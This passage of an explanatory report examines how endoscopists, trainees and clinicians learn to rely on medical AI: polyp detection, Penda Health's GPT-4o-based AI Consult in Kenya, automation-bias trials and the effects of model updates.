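Her results with AI would hardly change, so a hospital that checked only those would notice little wrong. But the number of missed adenomas would rise by more than half. She would also notice fewer of the software's failures, six instead of 7.5, so it would seem slightly more reliable to her as she became worse at checking it. In practice she would probably start out finding fewer than 7.5 of the unmarked adenomas, because they tend to be the difficult ones.

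The studies in Poland, Norway and Japan counted what endoscopists found without AI. They did not directly measure how often endoscopists found polyps that the software had failed to mark. Researchers could count such polyps from recordings of examinations with the software on. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track results with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off.

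### Trainees: a crutch or a teacher

AI might weaken an experienced endoscopist's independent view, and it might keep a trainee who always works with it from developing one. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that trainees could come to depend on the software, which would hide their lack of skill until they had to work without it. Troya and colleagues worry that trainees will not learn the wide search pattern of the best endoscopists.

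Trainees find more adenomas with AI. Altal and colleagues pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, in which the endoscopists were trainees or had relatively little experience. AI raised their adenoma detection rate by about seven percentage points but did not increase the number of advanced adenomas they found. In one of the trials, *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality* (2024), experts examined each patient again straight after the trainee and found that trainees had missed 25.6% of adenomas with AI and 38.6% without it. But results like these would look much the same whether trainees were learning from the AI or depending on it, and Altal and colleagues caution that the trials do not show that AI produces more competent independent endoscopists.

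The best evidence that trainees learn from AI comes from Krakow. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, looking at the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did without AI after training. The AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%. The AI-trained group also found more serrated lesions (12.5% against 7.1%) and typically took nine minutes to withdraw the camera, compared with eight for the other group.

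Orzeszko and colleagues think the false boxes may have helped, because a trainee who has to check every alert gets used to examining the bowel wall closely. But experienced endoscopists dismiss most false boxes at a glance. The longer withdrawals fit this explanation, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of examinations.

The study included 6,000 patients but compared only three AI-trained endoscopists with three others, so the difference in detection is less precise than the number of patients suggests. Even if AI training made no difference, the three AI-trained endoscopists would be the best three of the six by chance one time in 20. Trainees' detection rates vary widely, from 14% to 36% in one study that the paper cites. The six may also have had different teachers, and nobody recorded how good they were during training.

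In Norway, the less experienced endoscopists showed no lasting benefit or harm from using AI. They found more polyps while it was on, but once the researchers accounted for which endoscopist had done each colonoscopy, the results after its removal were about the same as before. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so they were not complete beginners. Three of them did 25 or fewer after the AI was removed, too few to reveal a modest improvement or decline.

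A box also gives trainees only limited feedback. Ann, the archaeology professor, could correct her student Sue because she saw where Sue was putting the tape measure. Most polyp-detection software can point out a polyp, but it doesn't alert a trainee when she is withdrawing the scope too fast or has left part of the bowel wall unseen. One system in the pooled trials, EndoAngel, gives feedback on both. Levartovsky and Kopylov want trainees to have regular sessions without AI, in which a supervisor could see how well they search on their own. To find out whether AI helps or hinders learning, researchers would need to assign trainees at random to learn with or without it, then test them all with the software off.

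## Language models as advisers: learning a system that answers in prose and keeps changing

Polyp-detection software does one job, so an endoscopist has to learn about only two kinds of mistake. The software can draw a box around normal tissue, or it can miss a polyp. A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and composes its answers word by word. It will respond to almost any medical question, and it can go wrong on each in a different way. Radiologists had to work out why their software had marked part of an image, but a language model gives a fluent explanation whether its answer is right or wrong.

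A language model's behaviour is also less stable. The model usually picks each word with some randomness from the most likely candidates, so the same notes can produce different advice on different occasions. This variation is real, whereas PROMAM followed fixed rules and only looked erratic to radiologists because they could not see those rules. The developer may also replace the model with a new version, and the clinician's screen may look the same afterwards.

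### A button in the patient's record

Some of the best evidence on how clinicians work with such a system comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year supervised internship and works without a doctor in the room. In February 2024, Penda added a button called AI Consult to its electronic records. Clicking it sent the visit notes, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI model, which returned advice on diagnosis and treatment.

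*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports what 42 staff members thought of the system. Clinicians had noticed several recurring weaknesses. The model recommended medicines unavailable in Kenya and tests that small clinics did not offer. Its advice on fluids for dehydration and on diabetes medicines sometimes differed from Kenyan protocols, and it could mistake a local brand of cough syrup for an antibiotic. Clinicians could recognise all these errors at a glance, much as radiologists recognise common false prompts.

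Use of the button rose from 4% of visits to 47% in eight months. But some clinicians pressed it only for complex or ambiguous cases, so they got no second opinion when they were confident but wrong.

A panel of Kenyan physicians later reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, or 7.8% (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). The most common problem was an unsuitable medicine (54 cases), followed by failure to mention a critical possible diagnosis (37). Clinicians can spot an unsuitable medicine by reading the advice, but to notice a missing diagnosis they have to think of it themselves.

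The variety of cases makes such errors hard to learn. At that rate, a clinician who consulted the model on 400 patients would receive about 31 pieces of harmful advice. About ten would be missing diagnoses, spread across coughs, rashes, stomach pains and other complaints, so she might never see the same omission twice.

Even experts find it difficult to count the errors. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda's staff had earlier audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of those outputs had been harmful by the panel's standard, the chance of finding none would have been less than one in a thousand. Either the cases differed a good deal or the two groups of reviewers judged harm differently.

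Agweyu and colleagues' most worrying result is that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The second figure should probably be about 25%, because clinicians reduced a risk in their notes in 118 cases and kept a risky plan despite helpful advice in 362. The comparison is also uneven. The researchers audited the most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as advice that endorsed a mistake the clinician had already written down. A clinician follows such advice by leaving her plan as it is, but she usually has to change her plan to follow beneficial advice. The figures may therefore reflect clinicians' reluctance to change their minds rather than a preference for bad advice.

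### Green, yellow and red

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with an automatic check. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The software adds instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise the relevant guidelines and give examples of good and bad entries. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still keep her decision. If she changes the entry, the check runs again.

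Penda gave this version to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025, and studied the results with OpenAI. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits for errors. The table covers the period from March onward, and its error rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published reductions.

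| Part of the visit | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The physicians rated only the notes, in which a clinician who asks about fever but doesn't record the answer looks the same as one who never asked. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may be better record-keeping. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those seen with the tool and 4.3% of those seen without it were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

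The tool had a much smaller effect in its first month, when clinicians had training but no coaching. Diagnostic errors were 6% lower and treatment errors 4% lower, and neither reduction was statistically significant. The software also ran silently for the clinicians without the tool, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. At first, both groups finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved.

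After reviewing the alerts and judging most of them sound, Penda's managers began to push clinicians to act on them. A colleague at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limitations and coached clinicians weekly. Meetings covered real visits in which a red alert had improved care. Managers told each clinician how often she left alerts unresolved and how she ranked among her peers. They also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been sending patients to the pharmacy before recording the prescription, so the alert came too late. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at about 40% without it.

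Coaching probably helped, but Penda had also repaired the software during the first month, before the coaching began. Penda made the responses faster and rewrote the instructions to reduce needless alerts. In the early weeks, red alerts had also not always appeared when they should have. From March, clinicians had both coaching and a better tool, so the study can't separate the two effects.

The coaching also encouraged clinicians to rely on the system more than it encouraged them to judge when to rely on it. Managers measured how often clinicians resolved red alerts, but not how often they were right to leave one unresolved. By the end, at least a tenth of the clinicians resolved every red alert. They counted as the best users, although some of the alerts they followed may have been wrong.

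The ratings show what a clinician could usefully have learned about each colour.

| Final colour | Diagnosis errors | Treatment errors | Errors in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

Errors in diagnosis and treatment were more likely when the tool showed red. But raters still found a treatment error in a third of the visits where it showed green for treatment, so the green tick deserved much less confidence than it suggests. For tests, the colour did not help predict errors. A clinician would have trouble discovering either problem from her own work, because she rarely hears which of her green visits contained a mistake.

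### Learning medicine or learning the tool

Clinicians with the tool also came to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits in which any part of the record was red at its first check fell from 45% to 35%, while the share among clinicians without the tool stayed between 45% and 50%. The revisions to the software can't easily explain the difference, because they would have affected the silent checks in the same way.

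Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned from the tool's feedback and were avoiding mistakes before any alert appeared. Several clinicians said they had learned from the tool, and red alerts became rarer even for history-taking, the earliest stage of a visit, when clinicians have had little advice from it.

However, a clinician can also avoid alerts by learning what triggers them. Penda's instructions made missing vital signs, such as pulse and temperature, a reason for a red alert. A clinician who starts measuring them in every patient has improved her care, but one who always measured them and now enters them sooner has only learned about the tool. One clinician complained that the tool marked injections red even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting up all medicine. Prescribing tablets instead would have avoided that alert but made the treatment worse.

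There is a hint of this second kind of learning in the study. Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the visits, and the ratings from one of them, GPT-4.1, showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that if a language model checks clinicians' notes all day, the clinicians may come to write notes that language models rate highly.

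A better test would be to switch the tool off and see whether the improvement lasts, as researchers in Norway did with polyp detection. Until somebody does that, it seems most likely that clinicians learned some medicine and some documentation habits, neither of which would help them recognise an incorrect red alert.

### A randomised trial with patients' outcomes

Four days after that study ended, a mostly different team began a randomised trial of the same tool at 16 Penda clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed their patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment as failed if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered harm from a wrong prescription.

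Treatment failed in 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Independent physicians again gave better ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool.

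Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A trial of this size provides little evidence about how often that happens, because serious outcomes are rare in primary care.

In the trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 284 cases. By the panel's standard, clinicians relied on the advice too little far more often than they relied on it too much.

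The panel may have judged the clinicians too harshly because it worked from written records, which may not show that a clinician skipped a recommended test because the patient couldn't pay for it. Still, such reasons probably didn't justify most of the 716 responses the panel rejected. The trial also added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas in the earlier study Penda had ranked clinicians by how often they resolved alerts.

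### Wrong advice from a fluent adviser

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) controlled when the model was wrong, which the Kenyan studies could not do, by planting errors in its recommendations. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

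| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The averages understate the effect of a wrong answer, because half the cases in the second group had good advice. If physicians in that group did as well on those cases as the first group did overall, their first choice was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Twenty hours of general training evidently did not protect them well against wrong advice.

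But the trial had no group that diagnosed the cases without the model, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. The physicians who received wrong advice had also lost the benefit of right advice, and some of the gap may come from that loss rather than from harm done by the wrong advice. As in the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the design also gave physicians no error pattern to learn from experience.

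Good writing can make a wrong answer harder to reject. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* describes a study that Taehee Lee and colleagues published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers interpreted chest images from 100 patients, first alone and then with one of two language models that gave reasons for their answers. The model built on GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases, and the one built on GPT-4o was right in 27%.

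Readers had 1.71 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer when its rationale was of better quality. Expertise in the type of imaging cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by almost half (an odds ratio of 0.54). Suppose a reader without that expertise accepts 40% of poorly argued wrong answers. Better rationales would raise her rate to 53%, and expertise would then lower it to 38%. Better rationales also helped readers by making them less likely to reject correct answers.

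Expertise probably helps because a specialist can check the reasons against the image, while a less expert reader can judge little more than whether they sound right. Another possible explanation is that wrong diagnoses that nearly fit the image are easier to argue for well, and would tempt readers even without the argument. The study used unusual teaching cases and only ten readers, so the exact odds ratios matter less than their direction.

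Citations give a clinician something to check, but they may not solve the problem. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

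The physicians' judgements of the citations had a great deal to do with whether they changed their minds.

| | A citation seemed to support the model | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues treat the fall from 92% to 35% as a safety risk, and physicians did abandon 15 correct answers when a citation seemed to back a wrong one. But the top row contains many more cases. In the 144 cases where a citation seemed supportive and only one of the physician and the model was right, the model was right in 121, or 84%. A physician who always switched in these cases would have gained 121 correct answers and lost 23. Relying on citations that seemed supportive was therefore sensible, even though it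 led to errors.

The citations may also have had less influence than the table suggests. Physicians judged them after seeing the model's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support in the text. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, and the bottom row covers only 48 decisions.

Clinicians differ in how much they check such a system. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, gave 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians a system called AICare. A prediction model calculates the patient's risk, and charts show how that risk has changed and which measurements affected it most. A language model then writes a summary and a recommendation. Senior clinicians explored the underlying data more actively than juniors did and tried to find fault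 with the system's logic. Juniors used the output to organise their own analysis.

Juniors who lean on the system's structure may be less likely to notice when it leaves something out. But the study does not show that the seniors' checking helped. Across all 16 clinicians, confidence rose significantly with AICare while accuracy stayed about the same, so if they were well calibrated without it, they were slightly overconfident with it. The language model's summary may also sound just as reasonable when the prediction is wrong, a danger Lim and colleagues raised. A clinician can guard against this by going back to the patient's measurements, as the senior clinicians did.

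### When the model changes

Everything a clinician learns about a language model's errors is knowledge of a particular version. Bansal and colleagues, who found that people sometimes did worse after an update that made an AI system more accurate, proposed measuring how far a new version preserves the old one's successes:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

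Suppose the old version is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. The clinician has learned to recognise the other 100 and decides those herself, with 85% accuracy. The new version is right in 940 cases. It corrects 70 of the old mistakes but makes 30 new ones, so it is still right in 870 of the 900 cases the old version got right, a compatibility of about 97%.

| | AI alone, right (of 1,000) | Clinician with AI, right (of 1,000) |
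|---|---|---|
| Old version, pattern learned | 900 | 985 |
| New version, clinician still uses the old pattern | 940 | 955 |
| New version, new pattern learned | 940 | 991 |

The update improves the AI by four percentage points but makes the pair three points worse, because the clinician accepts all 30 new mistakes and keeps overriding the AI on the kinds of cases it used to get wrong, most of which it now gets right. No real clinician knows an error pattern this perfectly, so the actual loss would be smaller. Clinicians who learned the old version best have the most to lose from an update, while one who had never learned the pattern and simply followed the AI would gain the full four points.

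The two models in the *Radiology* study show how large such a change can be. Nearly three quarters of the GPT-4o version's answers were wrong, so a radiologist who had learned to doubt most of them would have been right. If she doubted the GPT-5 version as much, she would reject many correct answers.

Clinicians may not know that something has changed. One at Penda complained that AI Consult "keeps on changing the approach of management". Random variation might have caused this, although in the later trial the developers kept the randomness setting low. The cause might also have been a revision of Penda's instructions, which changed several times in the first month. Or the advice may have changed for a good reason, because each new check includes whatever the clinician has added to the notes. She would need to respond differently to each cause, but all three look the same on her screen.

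Some of what clinicians learn about a system stays true after an update. In 2024 clinicians learned that the first version of AI Consult overlooked local drug supplies and Kenyan protocols. Penda added more local guidance to the instructions for the second version, yet some clinicians in 2025 still asked it to cover locally available drugs, and one had found problems with its advice on meningitis and heart attacks. Weaknesses like these come from information the system wasn't given, as did the French mammography tool's mistakes with surgical scars. Knowledge of what a system lacks is likely to last longer than knowledge of its quirks, such as reading "FGC", a Kenyan clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. A new model might read that abbreviation correctly but misread another.

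Research goes out of date for the same reason. All the results from the automatic version of AI Consult come from GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released more capable models before the trial's results appeared. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one point in time, not a fixed estimate of what such systems can do. A newer model would probably give better advice, but the trial can't show whether clinicians would follow more of it.

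At Urbanside, American regulations kept the radiologists' tools the same throughout the study, so what a radiologist learned in the first month was still true in the tenth. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, and Penda designed the software so that the model could easily be replaced. In their safety review, Agweyu and colleagues want health systems to monitor such tools continuously, as they do new drugs, but doubt that developers will do this work unless regulators require it.

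Penda could already do part of this, because its software can run without showing anyone the results. Before an update, it could run the old and new versions silently on the same visits and ask physicians to review a sample of the cases where the versions disagree. The clinics could then tell clinicians which kinds of advice had become more reliable and which less. That would spare clinicians from discovering the new mistakes on their own patients, although the comparison would miss any mistake that both versions make.
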